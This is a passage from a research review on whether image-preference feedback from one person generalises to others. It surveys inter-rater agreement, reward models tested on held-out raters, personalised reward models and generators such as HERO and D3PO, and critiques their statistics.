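Images also differ in how much they divide people. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) found sets of images with the same average beauty that divided people either a lot or only a little. A developer therefore can't rely on a pooled reward model to rank images by average reward. When 52 new participants tried to predict their own ratings of these sets, they got the average right but not the spread. A trainer probably can't tell a developer which of the trainer's own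 judgements are contentious.

Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.79 between people and 0.87 within a person, so nearly everything stable was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, likewise found that the type of judgement affects how much people share. In an earlier version of the paper, shared variance was larger for directly visible traits such as masculinity, while variance specific to individual raters was larger for trustworthiness. By analogy, feedback on whether a picture contains the three dogs in the prompt should carry over to other people better than feedback on whether it is beautiful.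 Most image-preference datasets combine both questions in a single choice.

### Agreement on generated images

The first agreement figures for generated images come from the large preference datasets of 2023. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, as did a researcher and an annotator, while two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The 65.3% between annotators corresponds to a correlation of 0.46, close to what Hönekopp found for faces before removing slips. The annotators' figure may overstate agreement among ordinary users, because these annotators had trained on written criteria for resolving conflicts and inspectors sent back invalid work.

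Pick-a-Pic has no comparable figure. The closest is the 68.0% accuracy of the annotators who predicted users' choices.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, offer the best view of how the choice of pairs changes agreement. Ten annotators ranked every set of test images, which gave 153,000 comparisons among nine generators and some real photographs. Agreement depended on which two sources supplied the pair:

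| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator | 93.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAFITE, another weak one | 88.3% |
| DALL·E 2 and real photographs | 67.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 2 | 66.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two weak ones | 61.6% |

If a share p of people prefers one image, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 93.1% means about 96 people in 100 pick the same image, and 61.6% means about 74 do. In the first case, one image is plainly broken. In the second, both are poor in different ways, and people have to decide which fault bothers them less. All of these generators are now obsolete, but the pattern matches what Hönekopp found with faces. A dataset full of pairs with very unequal quality will make taste look widely shared, and a developer who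 compares images from one good current generator should expect agreement near or below the lowest figure in the table.

Later work supports this. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images from two systems as if choosing a designer's sketches for a presentation. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 and 0.58 for two collections of prompts based on photo captions, but 0.33 for a third collection. When the annotators did not agree at all, both systems had typically produced relevant images.

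Agreement looks much higher in some datasets because of how it is measured. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators scored each image on five-point scales, and all three were within one point of each other about 85% of the time. Much of that agreement comes from the scale. If scores fell on the five points in the proportions 5%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 10%, three people scoring at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other 46% of the time. The 85% is well above chance, but it isn't comparable to the 65% agreement on preference pairs.

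### Agreement on harm

Developers also tune generators to avoid harmful images, which would be easier if people agreed more about safety than about taste. In the largest study of this, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 prompts and the images generated from them, which showed sexual content, violence or bias. They recruited raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and kept the 637 people who passed attention checks. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it. People from at least 20 of the groups rated each image.

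Overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Demographic groups differed only slightly on average. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The same probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest ethnic gap, and 0.503 for the youngest age band compared with the oldest. If scores follow bell curves, 0.57 means that the two groups' averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. With groups of equal size, that gap explains less than 2% of the variation between raters. When people judged harm to others, the probabilities were closer to 0.5, at 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

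Averages can hide differences between groups over which images are harmful. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, but close to 1 for most groups. If agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 would mean agreement of only 0.33 within the group, so most of the disagreement would remain even among people of the same age and ethnicity.

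Small differences can still change decisions about particular images. The team simulated safety reviews by drawing five raters at a time. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black reviewers each tended to flag 24 to 28 that reviewers from outside their group would have passed. A generator tuned on one person's safety judgements could fail to avoid such images, however carefully that person worked.

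It is still unclear whether people agree more about safety than about taste. The closest equivalent to DIVE's 0.24 in the taste studies is the share of all variance that comes from the image itself. This was 0.16 for abstract paintings and 0.26 to 0.34 for Hönekopp's faces, so the figure for harm falls in between. But Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier reviewers had split, which lowers agreement just as choosing faces of middling appeal does. Agreement would presumably be higher on an ordinary mix of images, most of them plainly harmless and a few plainly harmful. Raters also judged each image only once, so some of the disagreement may come from slips. A fair comparison would have the same people judge randomly chosen images for both beauty and harm, and do so twice.

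### From finished images to a tuned generator

These measurements give a rough limit on what the colleague could gain when the illustrator picks the best of several images. The colleague would gain at most about a quarter as much as the illustrator for abstract paintings, nearly two-thirds as much for faces that vary widely in appeal, and a sixth as much for faces of similar appeal. Images from a single good generator are probably most like the faces of similar appeal.

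That estimate assumes that the colleague sees the same kind of images as the raters, who judged finished images from a fixed set. Tuning produces new images, and it can push a style further than anything in that set or introduce side effects that nobody rated, such as the drift towards cartoons in Black and colleagues' experiments. The colleague would also type different prompts and see the illustrator's taste in every result. Two people who agree on 65% of pairs might both enjoy the tuned generator, or one of them might soon tire of it, and we can't predict which from their agreement on finished images.

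## Tests of reward models on people they were not trained on

Agreement between two people limits how well a model of the illustrator could predict the colleague's choices, but a real reward model may do much worse. To measure the gap, researchers train a model on some people's choices and test it on held-out raters, whose choices were not used in training. Nearly all such tests train on a group, so they measure how well a group's preferences predict a new person's choices, and give only indirect evidence of how well one person's would.

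### Held-out raters in language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic test, which concerns InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The team divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings from four groups, tested it on the fifth, and then rotated the groups. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the others, so accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower for people the models were not trained on.

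The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Under the Gaussian formula, a perfect model of their shared preferences would have predicted about 80% of any person's choices. The models therefore lost more accuracy from capturing shared preferences imperfectly than from lacking data on the particular rater.

The team also hired a second set of contractors, who contributed no training data, to judge the tuned language model itself, InstructGPT. They preferred it to the original GPT-3 about as strongly as the first set did. The preference for the tuned model therefore carried over to new people, though the model was trained on feedback from a group rather than one person. The result doesn't show how much of the group's particular taste carried over, because InstructGPT also followed instructions more reliably and made up fewer facts, which nearly everybody wants.

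Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found much larger losses in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They trained the language model BERT on three sets of questions written by crowdworkers, and compared its accuracy on questions by new writers with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy dropped by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of new writers. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5. On MNLI, a far larger set about whether one sentence follows from another, it ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

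On the two smaller sets, accuracy was lower for new writers mostly because the training data included none of their questions, rather than because their questions were harder. When the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points.

The task probably explains most of the contrast with InstructGPT. Geva's workers wrote the questions, and people have writing habits that a model can exploit. BERT could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. InstructGPT's contractors only judged existing answers. They also followed the same detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which would make their judgements more alike. OpenAI also used a screening test to choose the first group of contractors, but that may have mattered less,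 since the unscreened second group agreed with each other even more often (77.3%). OpenBookQA came from only 84 people, one of whom wrote about a quarter of it, so a few people's habits could dominate.

The illustrator's evening of feedback resembles both cases because the illustrator judges machine-made images but also types the prompts, without instructions, as Pick-a-Pic's users did. A reward model that takes the prompt as input can learn a user's favourite subjects and phrasing along with their taste, but the subjects and phrasing won't help it with the colleague's prompts.

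### One reward model per designer

Among studies of visual material, DesignPref, by Peng and colleagues, is the closest to the illustrator's situation. It trained a separate model for each of 20 professional designers. Each designer judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from 100 descriptions. The designers took about 90 minutes each and also recorded whether the winner was "better" or "much better".

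The researchers used 360 of each designer's judgements for training, 120 for adjusting settings and 120 for testing. They started from UIClip, an existing model that scores screen designs, and retrained only its last layer to avoid overfitting. For comparison, they trained pooled models on all the designers' judgements, once with all 7,200 and once with a random 360. The table gives the average accuracy on a designer's own test choices, and how often the model also got the strength of the preference right.

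| Model | Training judgements | Winner correct | Winner and strength correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 360 | 60.16% | 34.37% |
| Personal, ignoring strength in training | 360 | 57.24% | 28.89% |
| Pooled, equal size | 360 | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| Pooled, all data | 7,200 | 57.45% | 41.23% |
| UIClip without further training | 0 | 55.07% | 23.97% |
| GPT-5 without examples | 0 | 57.70% | 31.35% |

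Personal models predicted the winner best, which suggests that a designer's own choices contain information that other designers' choices don't. But their margin over the full pooled model is 2.7 points, or about three test pairs per designer. This margin disappears if the personal models don't use the strength of preferences, and the pooled model predicts strength better.

The test was also effectively smaller than 2,400 independent judgements. All designers judged the same 120 test pairs, drawn from only about 20 descriptions because the researchers kept all pairs with a given screen together. A few screens that happened to suit one model would raise its score for many designers at once. The paper gives no error bars, and the uncertainty could be as large as the margin.

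The pooled model had 20 times as many judgements as each personal model but no additional screens, because it was trained on the same 360 pairs with 20 judgements on each. The equal-size pooled model was trained on 360 judgements drawn at random from the 7,200, which would cover only about 230 different pairs, while each personal model was trained on all 360. Some of the personal models' advantage over the equal-size pooled model may come from training on more screens.

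An average colleague predicts a designer's choices better than that designer's own model does, matching them 62.4% of the time. By the Gaussian formula, a majority vote of the other 19 designers would match about 70% of the time. All the models in the table are therefore weak, and we can't infer from their errors how private the designers' tastes are. Better modelling could raise both the personal and the pooled figures a good deal, and the gap between them could grow or shrink.

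Evidence from photographs suggests that better personal models are possible. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, collected 300 ratings from each of 30 people in their twenties. Their system combined a network trained on many people's ratings, the individual's own ratings, and a language model's interview with that person about their tastes. Its average error on new photographs was 0.549 on a five-point scale, smaller than the difference between a person's first and later ratings of the same photographs.

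The participants also tried to predict each other's ratings. Each studied 255 ratings and the interview notes of five other people, then guessed how those people had rated 45 more photographs. Their errors were the largest of all the predictors in the study, and the researchers thought this was probably because their own taste influenced their guesses. A trainer who gives feedback on a colleague's behalf may have the same difficulty, even if they know the colleague's choices in detail.

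Peng and colleagues did not test one designer's model on another designer's choices, although their data would allow it because everyone judged the same pairs. We can estimate the result from the Gaussian formula. Suppose a personal model learned shared and private taste in the proportions in which they occur, and designers repeated 80% of their choices. A model that matches its own designer 60% of the time would then match a colleague about 55% of the time. UIClip scores the same without feedback from anyone. The personal models' real figure might be somewhat higher, because they started from UIClip and kept whatever shared preferences it already reflected.

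### Substituting someone else's taste

Two studies from 2026 come closer to this kind of swap. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, predicted individual ratings of photographs in PARA, a dataset with 438 raters. Their method starts with a model fitted to other people's ratings and adjusts its predictions as a new person's ratings arrive. They measured accuracy by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks a person's photographs as that person did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

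| Ratings added to the starting model | Rank correlation with the person's ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| 100 of the person's own | 0.676 |
| 100 crowd averages | about 0.638 |
| 100 from randomly chosen other raters | about 0.625 |

Using strangers' ratings made the model slightly worse than using none. Crowd averages made almost no difference, presumably because the starting model already contained that information. If one person's ratings behave like the strangers' ratings did, adding them to a good crowd model should make it slightly worse for someone else. However, few raters had seen the same photographs, so the ratings substituted for each person's own may have come from several strangers, which would dilute any one stranger's taste.

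The same experiments compared a model of the crowd's taste, tested on people it had no data on, with a model fitted only to a person's own ratings. For photographs, the crowd model scored 0.640, while the personal model, fitted to 100 ratings, scored 0.606. For artworks, the crowd model did worse than the personal one, scoring 0.421 against 0.554, as the psychologists' agreement figures would lead us to expect.

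*PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of swapping a group's taste rather than an individual's. Twenty-five volunteers ranked three professional retouches of each of 1,000 portraits under five researcher-defined styles. The reward model adds together a part shared by all users, a part specific to the style and a small part specific to the user. On new users and new portraits, the shared part alone predicted 71.83% of choices. Adding the part for the right style raised this to 72.83%, while adding the part for a wrong style lowered it to 69.92%.

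Using the wrong style lowered accuracy by about two points, much less than the 22 points by which the common part beat guessing. Real differences in taste could have a larger or smaller effect, because the researchers set the styles in advance instead of finding them in people's free choices. The study also shows that shared preferences depend on the setting. PickScore, which learned from far more people but on a different task, predicted only 58.06% of the same choices.

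### How accuracy varies between people

A model can have high average accuracy and still work badly for some people. Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), examined this with AADB, a dataset of photographs with crowd ratings. They asked 165 new people which photograph they enjoyed more in each of 100 pairs, 20 of which were the same for everyone. People could also answer that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare, and the researchers counted these answers as "no preference".

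On average, the crowd's ratings predicted 42.7% of the answers in a task with three possible outcomes. Accuracy ranged from 28.75% to 57.5% across participants. Goree and colleagues concluded that the crowd ratings represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'.

The range is weaker evidence for this than it appears. With about 80 pairs per person, chance alone would give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, even if the ratings fitted everyone equally well. The lowest and highest of 165 people would then be near 28% and 57%, almost exactly the observed values. Real differences may exist, but showing them would take more pairs per person.

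A second finding is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers took a model that predicts general appeal and personalised it with each participant's answers on the 20 common pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but the standard deviation between people nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Personalisation evidently made predictions much better for some people and much worse for others. The researchers suspect that it works only when the 20 training pairs resemble the test pairs and the model's features describe that person's taste. The model may also have misjudged how often some people answer "no preference", which is hard to estimate from 20 examples.

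In the same study, age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict whether a person's answer would match the crowd ratings. A statistical model that also included features of the images explained only 2.3% of the mismatches. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model suits a particular person would probably have to ask that person.

Goree and colleagues go further and advise against evaluating personalised models on benchmark datasets, because the scores depend so heavily on who supplied the labels. They recommend studies with the people who will use the model. Two of them later took this approach in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025). Giving up benchmarks seems excessive, because they let researchers compare methods on the same data. But the argument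 supports publishing each person's results alongside the average, and testing on people from outside the original sample.

Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test of this kind in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, leaving whole demographic groups out of training. For people in those groups, rank correlations between the models' predictions and individual ratings ranged from 0.448 to 0.590 for photographs and from 0.111 to 0.573 for artworks, so the weakest predictions for art were almost useless.

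### General reward models on individual rankings

In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) built PIGBench, a benchmark that compares a single shared score with individual rankings of generated images. They used GPT-4o to expand short prompts into four versions each, with different styles and content, and generated one image per version. They discarded sets that seemed unlikely to divide people and kept 100. Annotators then ranked the four images in 5 to 15 sets by personal preference, which produced 75 user records. A shared score should do worse here than in ordinary use, because the sets people seemed likely to agree on were removed.

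Lee and colleagues also built PIGReward, a reward model that takes a user's earlier choices as input. It generates an explanation of each choice, derives criteria from the explanations, and scores two new images on those criteria. It needs no retraining for a new user but does need examples of that user's choices, so its results show few-shot adaptation. The table compares it with other models on PIGBench and three older datasets, using the accuracy that Lee and colleagues label "with tie".

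| Model | Given the user's past choices? | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 51.0% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| HPSv2 | No | 50.1% | 49.7% | 69.0% | 43.4% |
| ImageReward | No | 49.6% | 49.8% | 69.8% | 35.9% |
| UnifiedReward | No | 48.5% | 37.5% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | No | 59.9% | 35.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 61.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
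| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | Yes | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

Lee and colleagues also list an accuracy "without tie" and define neither measure. The two figures are mostly the same for models that name a winner directly, but they can differ greatly for models that return a score. PickScore has 51.9% with ties and 17.0% without on PIGBench, and HPSv2 has 50.1% and 6.7% on Pick-a-Pic. Nearly equal scores probably count as a tie, which earns half a point under the first measure and nothing under the second. By that rule, HPSv2 tied on 87% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs. It is less likely that HPSv2 chose the wrong image in 93% of pairs, because reversing its choices would then predict preferences very accurately.

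But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because some models score higher without ties than with them, including PIGReward on PIGBench (85.8%). No single definition seems to fit every row. The "with tie" figures are safer to use, although they pull the score of any model with many ties towards 50%. This may be why PickScore appears to do no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic, where Kirstain and colleagues measured 70.5%. The older reward models probably predict individuals' preferences better than the table suggests.

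PIGBench is also small. Nearly all its accuracies are multiples of 1/106, so it probably has about 106 test comparisons. That would give a model near 50% accuracy a standard error of around five points. PickScore's result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but PIGReward's 17-point lead over UnifiedReward is too large to be luck.

It is less clear how much of that lead comes from the user's past choices. GPT-4o was also given those choices, but did no better on PIGBench than UnifiedReward, which was not. Qwen2-VL-7B, the model PIGReward is built on, was given them too and reached only about 55% accuracy. Two rounds of training, one on explaining choices and one on turning explanations into verdicts, raised that to 84.9%. Accuracy also rose as the number of past choices increased from one to eight. Past choices apparently help a great deal, but only if a model has been trained to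 use them.

Lee and colleagues don't report how accurately PIGReward predicts one user's choices when it is given another user's past choices. This test would need no new data or training, and it would directly measure how much one user's record helps or harms predictions for another. If accuracy stayed near 85%, PIGReward would have learned mainly what these annotators have in common. If accuracy fell below that of the models given no past choices, the record would contain mostly preferences that other users don't share.

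PIGBench's comparison also leaves out HPSv3, a newer and better general scorer. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) includes it, using the same HPSv3 score for an image for every user. A personalised model still beat HPSv3 on every measure, including those of average preference across users.

### Scores on contested pairs

A developer could partly work around differences in taste if reward models gave similar scores to images that divide people, because tuning would then concentrate on what everybody wants. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score this way, using two sets of paired chatbot answers, with each pair judged by several annotators. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other, not counting cases where people had only slight preferences or none.

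Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. The researchers examined samples and found that length, format, complexity and other matters of style were common causes, as were prompts open to more than one reading. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in one set and 24% in the other. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

They then trained reward models and compared the gaps between the two answers' scores on different kinds of pairs. For one model, trained on combined ratings on a five-point scale, the gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than the one for ties. Training on every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

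Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small score gap could at least warn of disagreement. Suppose we pick one contested pair and one agreed pair at random and guess that the pair with the smaller gap is the contested one. With ordinary reward models, this guess was right only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the gaps were, if anything, larger on contested pairs. Two of these were published models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not make the gap a reliable warning.

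Models that return a spread as well as a score did better. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed identified the contested pair 55% to 57% of the time, but it predicted poorly which answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues improved on it by also using ties and the strength of preferences. Their model identified the contested pair 58% to 62% of the time, which is still far from reliable, and predicted preferences as well as an ordinary reward model.

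Language models used as judges have a similar fault. In one of the datasets, a standard judging prompt produced a winner on 73.1% of the pairs that annotators agreed about and 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed about. Studies that use such a judge in place of users may therefore report a clear improvement where real users would be split.

All of this evidence comes from text. The same check could be run on images with the HPSv2 test set, in which ten annotators ranked the same images. If image reward models behave like the text ones, and the scorer favours both grey images and five-fingered hands, tuning will move a generator towards one as readily as the other. The developer then couldn't tell from the size of the reward which change the colleague would welcome.

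## Image generators tuned by a single person

The colleague will use the illustrator's generator rather than a reward model, and tuning a generator can have side effects that a test of predicted choices would miss. The most detailed published example of tuning a generator on one person's feedback is HERO, which Hiranaka and colleagues first posted in October 2024. It needs only a few minutes of labelling per prompt, and a small demonstration in the paper shows that a personal taste can carry over to a new prompt. But none of the evaluators judged a model that someone else had tuned.

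### From 512 labels to a tuned model

An evaluator works on one prompt at a time. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 64 images. The evaluator marks every image as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. Eight rounds give 512 labels. Evaluators took about half a second per image and three to five seconds to choose the best, so labelling for one prompt takes just under five minutes, not counting the wait while the model trains between rounds.

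Good and bad are only two grades, which gives reinforcement learning little to work with. HERO therefore trains a small network to turn each image into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that good images end up close to the best one and bad images far from it. For each set of one best, one good and one bad image, the loss is

max{S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5, 0}

where S is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The loss reaches zero once the good image is more similar to the best than the bad image is, by a margin of 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would work only if S measured distance.)

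An image's reward is its similarity to the best image of the round. A good image might get 0.9, a barely good one 0.6 and a bad one 0.1, although the evaluator gave only two grades. DDPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, then uses these rewards to adjust a LoRA correction to the generator. To save time, HERO updates only the last few denoising steps.

HERO saves the starting noise behind every image the evaluator liked and reuses it in the next round, with a little variation, instead of starting from ordinary random noise. About half of the new images start near the noise of the best image, and the rest start near the noise of the good ones. Training therefore produces tuned weights and a stock of saved noise, and Hiranaka and colleagues use both to generate the final images.

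Choosing a single best image matters a good deal. On a prompt for a narcissus flower, the full method, which rewards similarity to that image, succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 82% when the reward was similarity to the average good image and 78% when good images earned 1 and bad ones 0. But rewarding similarity to one picture may also reward features the trainer didn't care about. If the illustrator's favourite has a low horizon, and the other labels don't show that the horizon is irrelevant, later images, including the colleague's, may all have low horizons.

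### What the success rates measure

Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO on four prompts with the untuned model, a longer prompt written by GPT-4, and DreamBooth. DreamBooth tunes a generator on a few reference images, in this case the evaluator's four favourites. A separate experiment used PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, as the reward for DDPO. The table shows how often each approach produced a successful image.

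| Prompt | Untuned | GPT-4 prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore reward | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

Apart from the PickScore column, these numbers are averages over three runs. Each run had a different evaluator, who gave the feedback and then scored 64 final images from each method. HERO scored highest with all three evaluators, which Hiranaka and colleagues take as a sign that it is robust to differences between people.

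That is a reasonable conclusion about the method, but it doesn't show that a model tuned by one evaluator would suit another. Testing that would require one evaluator to score images from another's model, which nobody did.

The success rates are also a poor measure of taste, because the evaluators followed written rules. A successful cat picture had to show one black cat in a usable box, with no part of its body passing through the cardboard. A successful mountain picture had to show the view from a train window, with the train itself out of sight and any rails usable. A green valley and a snowy peak would both count as successes, regardless of which the evaluator preferred. Another person following the same rules would probably have passed most of the same images.

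HERO's success rate on the cat prompt also varied across the three runs. Its standard deviation was 13 points, while chance alone would produce about five with 64 images per run. Some runs may have started from luckier noise, and some evaluators may have given more useful feedback or applied the rules more strictly. Because each evaluator trained and scored only one run, we can't separate these causes. Having all three evaluators score all three models would have helped separate them and provided a first test of transfer across people.

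### Green mountains and snowy mountains

The paper's evidence on personal taste comes from two evaluators who each tuned a model on the train-window prompt, one preferring green scenery and the other snow. Hiranaka and colleagues then gave both models a new prompt, "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill". The first model produced green landscapes and the second produced snowy ones.

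This is transfer across prompts, and the evidence for it is a set of sample images. The paper doesn't report how many hiking pictures were green or snowy, or how many would have been without tuning. The new prompt is also similar to the old one, since both include "beautiful mountains". Hiranaka and colleagues claim only that some preferences carry over to related prompts in some cases.

The saved noise also makes the cause uncertain. Each evaluator's hiking pictures started from the noise used to generate the train-window pictures that evaluator had liked. Starting noise can influence the colours and layout of the finished image, and the paper includes a proof that the two are statistically dependent. Some of the snow may therefore have come from the noise rather than the tuned weights. However, HERO's sampler adds fresh noise at every step, which weakens the influence of the starting noise.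 Two more sets of images would help settle the question, one from the tuned weights with new noise and one from the original weights with the saved noise.

If the noise caused most of the effect, a colleague who received only the illustrator's LoRA file would get images that reflect the illustrator's taste less than these pictures suggest. The colleague might prefer that, but it would be a misleading test of what the weights had learned.

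In a second demonstration, an evaluator tuned a model on the prompt "sexy" to produce less nudity, and the team then tested it on 14 other suggestive prompts. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%, though this test also used the saved noise. This result is more likely than the mountain result to hold for other people, because whether a picture shows a naked body is more a matter of fact than whether snow is prettier than grass. People would still disagree about borderline images, as they did in the study of harm by Rastogi and colleagues.

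### A crowd's reward on one person's task

The PickScore column shows whether tuning on the crowd's preferences helps with a particular request. It raised the success rate on three of the prompts by 13 to 36 percentage points. On the train-window prompt, the rate fell from 41.2% to 37.5%, compared with 99.5% after tuning on personal feedback. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that this request conflicts with general taste, since people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way.

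The drop may be due to chance. Each figure is based on about 200 images, so a gap of 3.7 points or more would appear almost half the time even if tuning had no effect. The evidence is firmer that 50 rounds of training on a crowd's preferences did not help with this prompt, though they helped with the other three.

The explanation is plausible but untested. PickScore takes the prompt into account, and the prompt includes a train window, so a picture without one should score somewhat lower. PickScore might also have given high scores to images that broke other rules, such as a scenic view of the train itself. Comparing its scores for mountain views with and without windows would be an easy check.

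The 99.5% also isn't evidence of private taste that the crowd lacks, because the longer prompt from GPT-4 reached 93.8% on the same task with no feedback. Most of what the evaluators taught the model here could have been put into words, and another user who wanted a view from a train would want the same thing. However, that user might not share the preference for snow.

### Who trained and who judged in other work

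HERO builds on D3PO, which Yang, Tao and colleagues introduced in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023). A person compares finished images, and D3PO assumes that every denoising step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Training makes the preferred steps more probable relative to a reference copy of the model. D3PO needs no reward model and doesn't have to hold the whole denoising process in memory at once, which would take more than 100 gigabytes.

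In one experiment, the D3PO team sorted 1,000 pictures of hands into normal and deformed in each of five rounds. Hiranaka and colleagues report that D3PO raised the share of normal hands from the untuned model's 11.9% to 33.3% with 5,000 labels, while HERO reached 34.2% with 1,152. Almost everyone wants normal hands, so other people would probably like the hands these models generate, but the results don't show whether more personal tastes carry over.

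For image safety, Yang and colleagues had one person annotate and another check the labels, citing "relatively minor variations in human judgments about image safety". Two people may be enough to train a generator to avoid obvious nudity, but some of Yang's prompts were as vague as "ambiguous beauty", and a different pair of people might have made different judgments about those.

A third D3PO experiment did use different people to give feedback and to judge the results. Over ten rounds of 4,000 prompts each, sixteen people compared two images per prompt and chose the one that matched the prompt better. Five other people then compared images from four versions of the generator on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time and the untuned model's 14.7% of the time. The preferences carried over to other people, but they came from a group, and how well an image matches a prompt is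 a more objective question than which image is nicer.

Computer programs supplied the feedback in the experiments in *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023). The method leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In a diffusion model, self-attention lets each part of a picture draw on the other parts. FABRIC lets a new picture also draw on images the user liked, and uses disliked images to steer it away from what they contain. The user's taste is therefore stored as a collection of pictures, which a recipient could look through and edit.

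In one test, the crowd-trained predecessor of HPSv2 simulated the user's feedback by picking one liked and one disliked image in each of three rounds. Images improved according to PickScore, another crowd-trained model. Both models represent average taste, so the result shows only that they broadly agree. Von Rütte and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes everyone has the same preferences. In a second test, the simulated user had a target picture in mind and liked whichever image came closest. The generated images became more similar to the target, but also much less varied.

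*PAPA* (Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues, July 2026) tunes the diffusion model itself on "real-time user feedback", without a reward model. The released code covers handwritten digits and fashion images. With digits, a preference can be as simple as wanting sevens. Two people would nearly always agree on whether an image shows a seven, so success on such a task is weak evidence about taste.

The table below lists who gave the feedback and who judged the results in the main experiments, including those with Bai and colleagues' steering method.

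| Experiment | Feedback from | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| HERO, four prompts | One person per model | The same person |
| D3PO, hands | The research team | The research team |
| D3PO, safety | An annotator and a checker | The same two people |
| D3PO, matching the prompt | 16 people | 5 other people |
| FABRIC, general taste | A crowd-trained reward model | PickScore |
| FABRIC, target picture | A program that knows the target | Similarity to the target |
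| Personal steering (Bai) | One Pick-a-Pic user's past choices | GPT-5.5, given the user's profile |

Some personalisation methods keep nothing from one user's feedback that could be applied to another person. The method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) asks the user to compare a few images from a ready-made pool and returns a favourite. It starts again for every new prompt, so it doesn't carry preferences over even between prompts from the same user.

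### The nearest thing to a swap

In one user study, reported in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, participants compared images optimised for their own taste with images optimised for other participants, images optimised with two general reward models, and the unoptimised originals. A learned preference model supplied the target for optimisation.

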